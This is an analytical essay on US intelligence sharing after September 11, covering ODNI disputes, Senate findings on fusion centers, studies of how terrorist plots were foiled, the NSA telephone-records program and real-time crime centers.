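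The agencies dispute this account. In NDTV's version of the story (2026), a CIA spokesperson said that the agency "participates fully" in the council's work and in the president's daily brief. An ODNI official said that the number of assessments was close to "historic trendlines". A US intelligence official told Reuters that the CIA had begun co-writing some assessments again in recent months. Jay Clayton, who became DNI in August 2026, has resumed the briefings to Congress on election threats that Gabbard's office had stopped.

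The Office of the DNI, which Congress created to remove barriers to sharing intelligence, has also imposed some. On July 20, 2025, Gabbard signed a memo about intelligence on the peace talks between Russia and Ukraine. CBS News' *Gabbard barred sharing intelligence on Russia-Ukraine negotiations with "Five Eyes" partners* describes a ban on giving it to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the closest American allies. The memo also restricted material on the talks to the agencies that had produced it. An official with enough authority to make agencies share intelligence can therefore also create stovepipes, as the DNI did here.

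After a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in Utah in September 2025, NCTC's director, Joe Kent, and his staff tried to look into the case. FBI leaders thought he was overstepping his authority. Two former officials told Reuters that the FBI then stopped sharing some intelligence with NCTC for several weeks. The FBI did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

After resigning in March 2026, Kent told interviewers that there was more work to do on possible foreign links and that FBI director Kash Patel had stopped it, as IBTimes UK's *Joe Kent Alleges FBI Halted Charlie Kirk Investigation* (2026) recounts. Federal and state authorities have maintained that the man charged with the killing acted alone. An FBI spokesman, quoted in the Independent Sentinel's *FBI Responds to Joe Kent, Calls Him a "Dishonest Hack"* (2026), responded that NCTC is not an investigative agency.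 He said the FBI had made an exception and let the center assess intelligence reports, and that these showed no connection to international terrorism.

Whoever is right about the killing, the dispute exposes a weakness in the 2004 law. Congress excluded purely domestic intelligence from the center's mandate, but someone has to examine a case to know whether it has a foreign side. The FBI holds most of the evidence, so it is in a strong position to decide. When the two agencies disagreed about authority, data sharing also suffered.

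There is little evidence so far that less integration has done harm. Reuters' sources described fewer joint assessments, gaps in what Congress received after the American interventions in Iran and Venezuela, and analysts who avoid conclusions the White House would dislike. Former officials warned of an incomplete picture like the one before September 11. None of those quoted named an attack the agencies missed or a decision that went wrong because of the disruptions. Nor did they show that the CIA's separate assessments were less accurate than joint ones would have been. Joint assessments can also be wrong, as the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons was.

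In The Bulwark's *America Is Blinding Itself*, a former American commander in Iraq predicted that staff cuts at the intelligence agencies would leave generals with worse information. He also wrote that in 2007, a team of intelligence specialists from different departments, working in his area, made his forces significantly better at finding their enemies. He gave no figures, but this claim is better grounded than his prediction because he saw the results and had to act on them.

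Harm could take years to appear, and agencies would have reasons to hide it, just as they have reasons to hide successes. But ODNI could easily settle part of the dispute by releasing its counts of how many joint assessments the National Intelligence Council has produced each year since 2004 and how many the CIA helped write. Its official described the trend to Reuters but gave no numbers.

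## What fusion centers have produced since 2003

Local police officers meet far more people in a day than federal agents do, so they are often the first to notice something odd. Fusion centers are state and local offices where police and federal agencies share and analyze threat information, so that what an officer notices can reach someone who can use it. The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* dates them to 2003. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) after September 11 to bring together the agencies responsible for borders, aviation security and disasters. DHS's *2013 Fusion Center Assessment* covered 78 fusion centers.

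### A working day

The Joint Regional Intelligence Center in Norwalk, which covers most of Southern California, had more than 80 full-time staff in 2012 and combined information from 166 law enforcement departments. Many fusion centers are much smaller. State and local governments own and run the centers and employ many of the analysts. DHS lends them intelligence officers and sponsors security clearances so that local staff can read secret reports. Some police officers at the centers also work for the FBI, as several Colorado state troopers did.

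Much of the work is routine. An analyst may look up an address for a detective, write a bulletin about a series of robberies, or pass a federal warning on to police chiefs. Occasionally a center receives a tip about terrorism. One car pulled over in the Los Angeles area, for example, had extremist literature on the back seat. The Norwalk center shared the information, which helped start an investigation, according to Michael Downing, who headed the Los Angeles police department's counterterrorism bureau.

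A tip could also reach Washington as a Homeland Intelligence Report, a short document that passes raw information to federal intelligence agencies without analyzing it. A DHS officer at the center drafted the report and sent it to headquarters. Reviewers there checked whether the information was useful and whether the department could lawfully keep and circulate it, since much of it concerned people in the United States. They then published the report or canceled it.

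A fusion center therefore integrates data, and it also integrates judgment if its analysts combine what they receive into an assessment. It barely integrates authority, since it can tell the FBI about a suspect but can't make the FBI investigate him.

### What the Senate investigators counted

In October 2012 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a 146-page report on a two-year examination of the centers. Its staff reviewed the Homeland Intelligence Reports that DHS officers at the centers had drafted between April 1, 2009, and April 30, 2010. There were 610 drafts, of which 574 were unclassified. The subcommittee counted what became of those 574:

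| Unclassified drafts | Number | Share of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 574 | 100% |
| Canceled at headquarters | 188 | 33% |
| Published | 386 | 67% |
| Published and related to terrorism | 94 | 16% |

Most of the published reports were about ordinary crime, such as arrests for smuggling drugs, cash or people. More than a quarter of the 94 terrorism reports appeared to duplicate information that the FBI already circulated through a faster system, and others repeated news stories or public websites. Without the FBI duplicates, at most 70 terrorism reports remain, or about one per center over 13 months.

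The 188 cancellations show that many DHS officers at the centers wrote poor reports and that reviewers in Washington were catching them. DHS had given the officers only about a week of training before they started reporting, and those who kept filing unusable drafts faced no penalty, so they had little reason to hold back weak reports. Review took time, and DHS published some reports months after the events they described. Reports that late can still add to a file on a long-term suspect, but they can't help stop an imminent attack.

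The duplicates wasted readers' time and could also mislead them. For example, the FBI might circulate a report of a police officer's encounter with a man on the watchlist, and DHS might publish its own report of the same encounter a month later. An analyst who reads both may think two officers in two places found the man suspicious, and count one clue twice. Intelligence agencies made a similar mistake with Curveball before the Iraq war.

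The subcommittee "could identify nothing that uncovered a terrorist threat" in the reports it reviewed. It also found no case in which a fusion center had helped disrupt an active terrorist plot.

How much the investigators' finding of no contribution proves depends on how many plots there were to find. Suppose, for illustration, that ten plots were under way in the United States during those 13 months. If the centers had a 10 percent chance of helping to uncover each plot, the chance of no contribution would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If they had a 30 percent chance, it would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. The finding is therefore strong evidence against a large contribution but weak evidence against a small one. The counts of canceled and duplicate reports are firmer evidence because they describe hundreds of documents and do not depend on how many terrorists were active.

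### Why nobody knew the cost

DHS could not tell the subcommittee how much federal money had gone to the centers. Its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

The range is wide because DHS did not track how much of each grant went to a fusion center, so the total depended on which projects an official chose to count. Congressional Research Service's *Fusion Centers* explains that most federal support came through the Homeland Security Grant Program. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which is part of DHS, gives this money to state governments, and they divide it among many projects. A state might use one grant to buy a records system that served a fusion center, several police departments and an emergency office. Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers* notes that states and cities also spent their own money.

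Spread evenly over 70 centers and nine years, the low end of the range, $289 million, is about $460,000 a year per center, and the high end, $1.4 billion, is about $2.2 million. If an analyst costs $120,000 a year, that would pay for about four analysts per center at the low end and eighteen at the high end. If terrorism reporting were their only job, one useful report a year would be a poor result for four people and a much worse one for eighteen.

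Fusion centers did more than produce Homeland Intelligence Reports, so dividing their total cost by the number of reports would be unfair. DHS officers wrote the reports, while much of the grant money supported state and local staff who also worked on drugs, gangs and robberies. The subcommittee had a good sample of the reports but a poor estimate of the centers' total cost.

### The replies and the subway plot

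DHS called the Senate report "out of date, inaccurate and misleading." The newest drafts in the sample were more than two years old when the report came out, so the complaint about age has some merit. But DHS had all the later drafts and could have repeated the subcommittee's count for 2011 to show whether the share of canceled and duplicate reports had fallen.

Officials also objected that the investigators had seen intelligence edited to protect secrets, which made it harder to judge how useful a report had been. This objection is reasonable for the subcommittee's verdicts on individual tips, but it matters much less for the 188 cancellations, because DHS's own reviewers made those decisions with access to the full text.

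A third reply, which Security Magazine attributes to a Fox report, was that the investigators had focused too much on what the centers sent to Washington and ignored what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials. DHS was right that the sample left this out, since neither a warning from Washington to a sheriff nor a local bulletin that helps detectives in the next county produces a Homeland Intelligence Report.

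The subcommittee's parent, the Senate Homeland Security Committee, sided with the department. Dansky (2012), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, reported that the committee issued a statement denouncing the report and crediting the centers with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases."

The best-known of those cases was that of Najibullah Zazi, an Afghan immigrant who traveled from Colorado to New York in 2009 and later admitted that he had planned to blow himself up on the subway around the anniversary of September 11. In a 2010 speech, Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano said that a fusion center near Denver had "played the key role" in combining information from the public with evidence that came in after the FBI arrested him.

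The Senate investigators found that the Denver center, the Colorado Information Analysis Center, had checked a few public databases and answered questions from reporters. State troopers based at the center did crucial work on the case, but they were also assigned to help the FBI, and the investigators concluded that the troopers would have done the same work without the center.

Napolitano counted what people at the center did, while the subcommittee counted what would not have happened without the center. Only the subcommittee's count measures the center's value, but it is harder to establish because it requires judging what the troopers would have done otherwise. That judgment looks safe in Zazi's case, since the troopers already had a direct line to the FBI. The subcommittee also thought existing channels would have produced the same work in another case claimed as a success, the 2010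 attempt to blow up a sport utility vehicle in Times Square.

The centers also raised false alarms. In 2011 the Illinois center reported that a hacker in Russia had stolen user names and passwords and broken into the control system of a local water district. The login was legitimate and came from a utility employee who was in Russia on a family vacation. The center had the login record but had not combined it with the fact that the employee was traveling, which it could have learned by calling him.

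Downing defended the Norwalk center more modestly than Napolitano had defended Denver's. He said there was "a lot of white noise, but there are occasionally gold nuggets". Besides the traffic stop, he mentioned a man who came to an Islamic center's youth group and tried to recruit its members to kill unbelievers. He did not know whether any of the cases had led to a conviction.

Republican staff on the House Homeland Security Committee also examined centers across the country and made recommendations, according to the committee's *McCaul, King Release Report on National Network of Fusion Centers* (2013). In the Congress that began in 2017, McCaul asked his staff to review how well the federal government coordinated with the centers and supported them. That review made sense for a committee that had already decided to keep the centers. But the Senate subcommittee had asked what federal taxpayers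 were getting, and advice on improving the centers does not answer that question.

### Counting reports, counting abilities, counting results

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, identified the problem in 2010, before the Senate investigators published their report. It said that if the centers were going to keep receiving federal support, DHS needed standard measures of what they achieved and what they added to national information sharing. DHS agreed, and in October 2013 it was still reporting its progress to GAO.

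By then DHS was assessing every center each year. DHS's *2012 Fusion Center Assessment* collected data on the centers' progress toward a set of capabilities, such as, in GAO's example, the ability to receive, analyze and pass on threat information. DHS said the program provided "an objective basis to demonstrate the value of fusion centers". But a center can have the ability to analyze threat reports without having analyzed any well, so the assessment could not show value in the sense GAO had asked about. DHS also said the results could help centers justify requests for money, which gave respondents a reason to rate their centers generously.

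Measuring abilities still has some value. A small town may have no serious fire in most years, so an inspector judges its fire brigade partly by checking the engine and running a drill. DHS ran exercises as well as assessments, and the exercises could have provided better evidence than either the questionnaires or the report counts. For instance, an examiner could hide traces of an invented plot among several hundred genuine but harmless police reports, give the same file to every center, and record how many centers missed the plot and how many harmless people each one flagged.

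In *How Do We Know What Information Sharing Is Really Worth?* (2014), Brian Jackson of the RAND Corporation reviewed earlier evaluations of information-sharing programs and concluded that solid methods for judging them were lacking. One difficulty he describes is that these programs usually pursue several goals at once. The same database may help a detective find a stolen car, warn a patrol officer that a driver is violent, and reveal a terrorist's associates. A program can do well on one goal and fail at another, and its funders may care about only one.

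For terrorism there is also a problem of numbers. Suppose half the country had fusion centers and half did not, and an evaluator wanted to know whether the centers raised the share of plots that the authorities stopped. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for the number of cases needed in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference:

cases in each group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

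Here p is the average success rate of the two groups and d is the difference between them. If the authorities stop 70 percent of plots without fusion centers and 80 percent with them, p is 0.75 and d is 0.10, so the evaluator needs about 300 plots in each group. If the whole country has ten plots a year, collecting all 600 would take 60 years.

Ordinary crime is much easier to study because there is more of it. If detectives solve 20 percent of robberies without a center's help and 23 percent with it, a study would need about 3,000 robberies in each group by the same formula, and large states could record that many in a reasonable time. The police departments that use a center most may simply be better run, which would bias the comparison. A state could deal with this by connecting its departments to a new system in random order and comparing those that had it with those still waiting.

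Such a study would show whether shared records help police solve robberies, but not whether they help prevent bombings. After a robbery, police have a victim and a crime scene, so they know what to search the records for. Still, if sharing made no difference even to robberies, it would be hard to believe it was preventing attacks nobody had yet suspected.

An audit could also follow a random sample of tips from start to finish, which would be cheaper. For each tip, the auditor would record when the center received it, whether the recipient already knew the information, and what the recipient then did. This would separate new information from duplicates without requiring proof that an attack had been prevented. The method would suit the kind of audit that California was considering for its fusion centers in 2026. The Senate subcommittee's staff showed that it's practical when they sorted 13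 months of reports by subject, fate and source.

How the centers are judged also matters politically. emptywheel's *The Senate Report on Fusion Center Fails to Ask or Answer* (2012), a blog post written two days after the subcommittee's report, objected to judging the centers by the reports they filed and the terrorists they found. Almost any center will fail in almost any year if the test is finding terrorists. A center judged on how well it helps local police can pass without doing anything about terrorism, but then it is hard to explain why money meant to prevent another September 11 should pay for it.

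### What people read and where they speak

Some of the worst reports in the Senate sample were about activities that the Constitution protects. One draft examined a Muslim community group's list, "Ten Book Recommendations for Every Muslim". Four of the books were by people listed in TIDE, NCTC's terrorist database. A DHS reviewer stopped the draft, explaining that the department could not report on someone's writings just because the author was in TIDE, and that the First Amendment protected them unless the text showed planning for violence or other crime, or advocated it. Other reports discussed American citizens who spoke at mosques or talked to Muslim groups about parenting.

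Civil liberties groups treat reports like these as a question of rights, but the reports are also bad intelligence. A plotter is probably no more likely than any other member of a community group to be linked to a reading list or attend a talk about raising children. If so, the likelihood ratio is about one, and even an accurate report gives an analyst almost no help in identifying a plotter.

Even a report with no useful information takes up the time of the officer who writes it and the several others who have to decide whether it's lawful. DHS prevented most of the improper reports from circulating, but any that got through added names to files that other analysts would search. Waxman (2012), in *Devastating Senate Committee Report on Fusion Centers*, thought the coverage of wasted money and civil liberties had neglected another of the subcommittee's concerns, which was that inaccurate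 or irrelevant information clogs the counterterrorism system. He traced part of the problem to the response to September 11, when agencies that had shared too little came under pressure to share more, which sometimes led people to pass on too much. He also thought the government had perhaps put too much effort into systems for collecting and sharing information and too little into ways of separating good information from bad.

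The reports may also have discouraged people from giving the police tips. The man who tried to recruit young Muslims at a youth group was a much better lead than any reading list, and the police probably would not have heard of him unless someone who was there told them. People are less likely to do that if they think the police are keeping records of what their community reads. Nobody has measured how many tips the police lost this way, but any lost tips would have come from the same source of information that the centers were supposed to use.

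Michael German and colleagues at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, found much the same faults ten years later. In *Ending Fusion Center Abuses* (2022), they argued that centers had spread inaccurate and biased warnings about protesters and minority groups, and that federal oversight was too weak to prevent this. They called on DHS and Congress to supervise the centers much more strictly.

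The Brennan Center campaigns for civil liberties, and a collection of bad reports cannot show how common bad reports are. Measuring that requires reading all the reports from some period, as the Senate staff did. But the later cases weaken DHS's 2012 claim that the criticism was out of date, because at least some of the same faults persisted after the reporting system the subcommittee studied had ended.

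### Present but not integrated

The House Homeland Security Committee returned to information sharing in September 2026 and found that intelligence is often present but not integrated. The Congressional Research Service had made a similar complaint in the centers' early years, writing that there was little "true fusion" in them. It defined this as comparing different sources of data, identifying what was missing, and then collecting it. Some centers shared a building with federal offices, but the researchers did not consider that fusion.

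A shared database is worst at the step of working out what information is missing. In the Illinois case, a center that followed the whole process would have seen a foreign login on an employee's account, noticed that nobody had asked him where he was, and called him. In the traffic stop near Los Angeles, the literature on the back seat was a reason to ask who else knew the driver. An analyst who only forwards the report leaves those questions to someone else, who may receive hundreds of similar reports that week.

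The House Intelligence Committee had said in a review a few weeks earlier that sharing with state and local partners needed to improve. The two committees' findings point to different remedies. A better connection may solve the problem if a sheriff's report never reaches the FBI. But if the report arrives and goes unread, a better connection will add to the unread reports, and the money would be better spent on analysts or on software that finds related reports. The Senate's figures for 2009 and 2010 fit the second case better, since plenty of reports were moving and a third of the unclassified drafts were not worth publishing.

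The figures are also old, and they cover only information sent to Washington. Almost the only evidence on what federal agencies sent to local police is the word of officials like Downing, who valued the information but could not say what had resulted from it.

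## How terrorist plots have been stopped

Several researchers have studied which methods catch terrorists by tracing failed plots back to the first useful clue. This is more direct than counting the reports that fusion centers filed. A Belfer Center policy brief explains that when a plot fails, at least something has worked. Hindsight can reveal the opportunities that officials missed before September 11, but not whether taking them would have prevented the attacks.

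### Where the first clue came from

In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) collected 176 plots and attacks against American targets that failed between 1987 and October 2010, excluding those in Iraq and Afghanistan. He used press reports, government statements and court records. He counted a plot as a failure if nobody carried it out, or if the attack killed none of its intended victims and caused no significant destruction.

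Fifteen of the plots failed when attempted, and the plotters called off nine others. Dahl could not tell what happened in 24 cases. Officials stopped the other 128 before anyone tried to carry them out. Dahl recorded every method that helped stop these plots, so one plot can appear in several rows.

| What helped stop the plot | Domestic plots (89) | Overseas plots (39) |
|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence | 66 | 14 |
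| Intercepted communications | 11 | 6 |
| Chance encounter with police | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence or operations overseas | 7 | 22 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 | 4 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
| Threats or announcements by the plotters | 5 | 0 |

Human intelligence helped stop about three quarters of the domestic plots. Most of it came from informants and members of the public who called the authorities, rather than from spies. The overseas figures are less reliable because Dahl could not determine why 16 of the 73 overseas plots failed, compared with 8 of the 103 domestic ones.

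*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2010) looked more closely at how cases began. It covers 86 plots from 1999 to 2009 that aimed to cause casualties or catastrophic damage to American targets outside conflict zones. Attackers carried out 18 and the authorities foiled 68. Using public sources, several staff members independently reviewed each case and recorded who supplied the first clue and, separately, what justified a full investigation.

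Federal law enforcement supplied the first clue in 20 of the 68 foiled plots, the public in 20, state or local police in 15 and intelligence agencies in 13. In 29 cases the clue was a report of a specific plot. Twelve of these reports were tips from the public, and another twelve came about because a would-be terrorist asked an undercover agent or informant for help. Only one plot came to light because someone noticed possible surveillance of a target, although officials had focused heavily on that kind of behavior.

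The first clue was enough to justify a full investigation in 31 cases. In 34 others, investigators first had to follow up the clue, for example by searching a home or watching a suspect. Only three full investigations were justified by a link to another investigation or to earlier intelligence, which Strom and colleagues labeled "connecting the dots".

Combined information probably mattered in more than the three cases counted. Another 17 of the first clues, about a quarter, were associations with known suspects. For instance, agents watching a suspect might see him meet a stranger in secret. They can follow that lead only if they know whom they are watching, and that knowledge may have come from another agency. The published counts do not show how often it did, so combined information could have mattered at the start of anywhere from 3 to 20 of the 68 investigations.

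### What the telephone records added

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The records listed which numbers had called each other and when, but not what anyone had said. Officials replied that this program and a second one, aimed at the communications of foreigners abroad, had helped avert more than 50 threats.

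Bergen, Sterman and colleagues (2014) tested the claim in *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, a report for the research organization New America. Their database covered 225 people who had been recruited or inspired by al Qaeda or similar groups and had been indicted, convicted or killed since September 11. They used court records and news reports to classify how each investigation began.

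Sixty percent of the cases began with traditional methods, most often tips from families or communities, which led to 40 people, and informants, who led to 36. The cases against 17 people, or 7.5 percent, began with NSA surveillance of some kind. Surveillance of foreigners abroad accounted for ten of those 17, and the telephone records for at most four.

All four were defendants in a single case. Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego cabdriver, and three others sent about $8,500 to al-Shabaab, al Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia. Counting people instead of plots gives more weight to cases with more defendants. The public record also does not show how the investigations of 62 people began. If NSA surveillance had prompted all of those investigations, its share would be 35 percent instead of 7.5. Bergen and colleagues thought the surveillance had played only a limited role in them, partly because informants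 appeared in 23 of the 62.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) is better evidence on this point because the board is an independent agency within the executive branch and its members could read the classified files.

Once the NSA had reason to suspect a phone number, the program let an analyst see every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and then one step further. If each number had 50 contacts and none overlapped, the three steps would reach more than 127,000 numbers. The agency could search almost instantly and go back five years, whereas telephone companies had to keep records for only 18 months. It could also find that a suspect and a known terrorist had both talked to the same third person, whom investigators might never have looked at if they had requested records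 for one number at a time.

The intelligence agencies claimed 54 successes for the two programs together, 12 of which involved the telephone records. The board sorted those 12 by what the records had contributed, sometimes putting a case in more than one category.

| What the telephone records contributed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no apparent American link | 5 |
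| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helped set priorities in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Helped identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Led directly to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
| Directly helped disrupt a plot | 0 |

The FBI had investigated Moalin, the one suspect counted as unknown, years earlier, and his number had already come up in other open investigations. The case also does not show that the program's speed mattered, because the FBI took about two months to start monitoring his calls.

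The plot against the New York subway was one of the officials' main examples. Najibullah Zazi had emailed an al Qaeda courier in Pakistan, whom the NSA was already monitoring, for advice on mixing explosives. The FBI identified Zazi by demanding records from a communications provider. The telephone database later supplied a previously unknown number for one of his accomplices, Adis Medunjanin, but the FBI already suspected him.

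Officials also argued that having the whole country's phone records might have prevented September 11. In early 2000 the NSA listened to calls between an al Qaeda house in Yemen and a man called Khalid, without knowing his number. He was Khalid al-Mihdhar, calling from San Diego. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board pointed out that the agency knew the number in Yemen and could have asked American telephone companies for any calls to or from it, so it did not need everyone's records to find him.

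The board accepted that a tool can be useful without supplying the decisive clue, for example by ruling out an American connection, which saves investigators time. But the board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

A narrower successor program did little better. According to *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020), between 2015 and 2019 the NSA wrote 15 reports that cited call records, and only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. The FBI vetted a person named in one and took no further action. The other led it to open an investigation. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board cites figures showing that the NSA received more than 1.1 billion records, including duplicates, from 2016 to 2018. The NSA suspended the program in early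 2019 because it had trouble complying with the rules.

### Precise warnings and receptive officials

Dahl concluded from the failed plots he studied that plots usually failed because officials had obtained precise intelligence about what particular people were planning. After September 11 and again after the Christmas Day attempt, officials assumed that the information needed to stop an attack was usually in the files already and that analysts only had to put it together. Dahl disagreed, because the intelligence needed to stop the next attack had probably not been collected, so better analysis of existing files would not find it. He expected the Obama administration's changes after Christmas 2009, which concentrated on analysis, to do little to produce it.

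Precise intelligence also has to reach someone willing to use it. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Dahl compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. He argues that before both battles, intelligence officers had relevant information, analyzed it and presented it. Commanders did not accept warnings of a carrier attack before Pearl Harbor, but Admiral Chester Nimitz did before Midway. In terrorism cases, Dahl puts more of the blame on a lack of specific intelligence, but vague intelligence is also easy to reject. START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, quotes him as saying that a decision-maker "isn't going to buy it" without solid evidence, as with a warning to the Federal Aviation Administration before September 11 that terrorists might use hijacked airliners as bombs.

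Wohlstetter emphasized signals lost in noise. If Dahl is right, the signals before many attacks were too weak to persuade anyone, even if someone had picked them out. In that case, giving analysts access to more files would help less than finding one person who knew what the plotters intended.

By Dahl's argument, September 11 was mainly a failure to collect the right intelligence. Bergen and colleagues and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board looked at the Mihdhar case and blamed poor sharing instead. The two explanations are compatible, because if the CIA had shared the names of Mihdhar and Hazmi in 2000, the FBI could have asked its San Diego informant about them, which might have produced the human intelligence that Dahl considers most useful. His argument is persuasive about sifting large collections of reports for hints, but weaker against sharing names that an informant's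 handler could ask about.

The Christmas Day plot is also a difficult case for Dahl's argument. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab's father gave a family tip, the most common kind of first clue in New America's data, but his warning did not describe a plot. Connecting it to the other reports would have given officials some of the precision that Dahl thinks they need.

*39 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11* (Carafano, Zuckerman and McNeill, 2011), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organization, credited the foiled plots "overwhelmingly" to the Bush administration's policies on information sharing and intelligence gathering. But gathering more intelligence and sharing existing intelligence are different policies, and the total of 39 foiled plots does not show how much each contributed.

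Later evidence is consistent with Dahl's findings, though much of it is his own. In a study published 20 years after September 11, Dahl found that traditional law enforcement tools had prevented the vast majority of the unsuccessful attacks he examined, which included a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* belongs to a larger project on 121 plots in the United States and 314 in allied countries between 1993 and 2017. That project compares failed and foiled plots with completed attacks. Dahl's 2011 study included only unsuccessful plots, so it could not make this comparison. He acknowledged that informants and tips might be just as common before successful attacks.

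### Secret successes and stings

Agencies keep some of their successes secret, as the House committee's review of NCTC observed. An arrest after a neighbor's call usually leads to a public trial, but an agency that intercepted a message may not want to reveal that it did. Public datasets therefore probably undercount plots that intelligence agencies stopped.

The undercount would have to be large to reverse the main result, though. In the data from Strom and colleagues, intelligence agencies supplied the first clue in 13 foiled plots, and police and the public supplied it in 55. Intelligence agencies would need 42 undisclosed successes to match that number. That is possible over eleven years, especially for plots abroad. But officials had good reason to disclose their best cases after Snowden's revelations, and the board that examined their telephone-records cases in secret was unimpressed.

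Stings distort the count of foiled plots in a different way. In a sting, an undercover agent or informant offers to help a suspect with an attack, and the police arrest him when he accepts. If the suspect would never have acted alone, the plot would not have existed without the sting, so stopping it raises the count without making the country safer.

In 12 of the plots, someone approached an undercover agent or informant. If none of these had been a real threat, and police had supplied the first clue in all of them, then excluding them would leave 56 first clues, of which police would have supplied 23, the public 20 and intelligence agencies 13. The share from intelligence would rise from 19 to 23 percent, so the pattern would be much the same even under these extreme assumptions. Dahl's figures are harder to correct in this way because his category of human intelligence includes both public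 tips and informants.

Some plots that did not begin with stings were doubtful too. One of Dahl's three case studies concerns six Yemeni-American men from near Buffalo, New York, who went to an al Qaeda training camp in the spring of 2001. The FBI learned of them from an anonymous letter and arrested them in September 2002, after one sent a strange email from Bahrain about a "very huge" meal. President Bush counted the group as an al Qaeda cell that had been broken up. But investigators found no firm evidence that the six intended an attack, and the men pleaded guilty to supporting terrorism, not to planning violence.

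Decisions about what counts as terrorism can change the results much more than stings do. Strom and colleagues found that 68 of 86 plots were foiled, a success rate of about 80 percent. They left out more than 135 attacks on property by animal rights and environmental groups, none of which the authorities had foiled. Including these would reduce the success rate to at most 31 percent. There were good reasons to exclude the attacks, which were small, received little news coverage and were a lower priority for investigators. The 80 percent figure therefore describes the plots that the police were trying hardest to stop.

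Researchers classify even the Christmas Day attempt differently. Dahl called it a failure because the bomb killed nobody, while Strom's group counted it as an attack that reached execution.

### What a first clue leaves out

The investigation that led to the Fort Dix arrests began with a tip from a store clerk. In January 2006 a group of men took a videotape to an electronics store in New Jersey to have it copied to a DVD. On the tape, a clerk saw men chanting and firing what looked like automatic rifles. He talked to his family and called the police the next day. Local officers sent a copy of the video to state homeland security officials, who passed it to the FBI.

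In the Fort Dix case, the FBI placed an informant among the suspects and later added a second to check on the first. Agents watched the group for 15 months and arrested the men in May 2007, when two of them tried to buy machine guns at the first informant's apartment. A jury convicted five of conspiring to kill soldiers at the Army base, and a sixth pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. Defense lawyers in such cases usually accuse informants of leading their clients into crime, and one of these informants was reportedly a convicted felon.

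A researcher looking for the first clue would record the clerk's tip. But the tip would have been of little use if the local police had not passed on the video, or if the FBI had not followed up. The count would not include these handoffs, even if they contributed to the result.

In an invented example, 70 out of 100 plots lead to a tip. Without shared records, police correctly follow up half the tips and stop 35 plots. With shared records, they can check names and connections more easily, so they correctly follow up 80 percent and stop 56. Anyone tracing the 56 foiled plots to their first clue would credit all of them to tips and none to shared records, although police would not have stopped 21 of them without shared records.

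How often this happens is unknown, but tips that did not stop a plot offer some evidence. Strom and colleagues found earlier clues in 7 of the 18 plots that reached the execution stage. In four of them, including September 11, Fort Hood and the Christmas Day attempt, officials disregarded the clue or did not pass it to the right agency. In the other three, the attackers were already under investigation or supervision, or had just been through extensive airport screening.

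David Headley, a Chicago resident who helped plan the 2008 Mumbai attacks, was the subject of several tips over the years, two of them from his wives. The authorities arrested him only in October 2009, when he was plotting against a Danish newspaper. Bergen and colleagues considered his case an argument for better information sharing. It at least supports having someone read all the tips about a person together, which requires shared records and someone assigned to review them.

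The Zazi case also depended on sharing. Before the NSA intercepted his emails, British intelligence had learned that the address he was writing to belonged to an al Qaeda figure and had told the Americans. The intercepted emails were the first sign of Zazi himself, but they would have been much harder to find without the British information. Prosecutors used evidence from ordinary foreign intelligence warrants in at least 48 of New America's 225 cases. Nobody outside the government knows whether those warrants came early in the investigations or long after someone else had identified the suspects.

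These examples support sharing information about identified people much more than they support searching everyone's records for signs of a plot. The telephone-records program was the largest attempt to find unknown suspects by following links across the whole population. The board, which had access to secret files, could credit it with only one success, and a doubtful one.

### Real-time crime centers

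Ordinary policing comes closer to a controlled test because police work on many more cases. Some departments run real-time crime centers, where staff watch street cameras, search police records and follow emergency calls as they come in. They pass what they find to officers who may still be on their way to the scene. Evaluators can compare how often police solve cases with and without a center's help.

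Such comparisons can easily mislead. Suppose police solve 40 percent of robberies recorded on camera and 10 percent of the others, whether or not a center helps. The center works on 100 robberies, 80 of them on camera, and detectives working alone handle another 100, 20 of them on camera. Police would solve 34 percent of the center's cases and 16 percent of the detectives' cases, so the center would seem to double the rate even though it had no effect. A fair evaluation has to compare cases that had similar evidence when the call came in.

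Even a well-designed evaluation would apply to only some terrorist plots. In 12 of the 68 plots that Strom and colleagues examined, police found the first clue while investigating other crimes. In 2005, for example, a gas station robbery in the Los Angeles area led police to a group planning attacks. A center that helps catch robbers sooner might also uncover plotters like these. It would help less in a case like the New Jersey store clerk's tip, where the FBI had the video but needed 15 months to establish what the men intended.

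## Leaks and breaches of shared intelligence systems

Everyone who can read a shared record can also copy it, and a hacker who breaks into a shared system can reach every contributor's records. The best-known American leak of pooled records came from a database that the government built in response to the September 11 attacks.

### State Department cables on a Pentagon network

American embassies report to Washington by cable, and the cables include candid accounts of foreign leaders. Kennedy (2011) told senators in *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy* that the State Department automatically sent cables to more than 65 agencies, based on the subjects each had requested. People outside those distribution lists did not see the cables.

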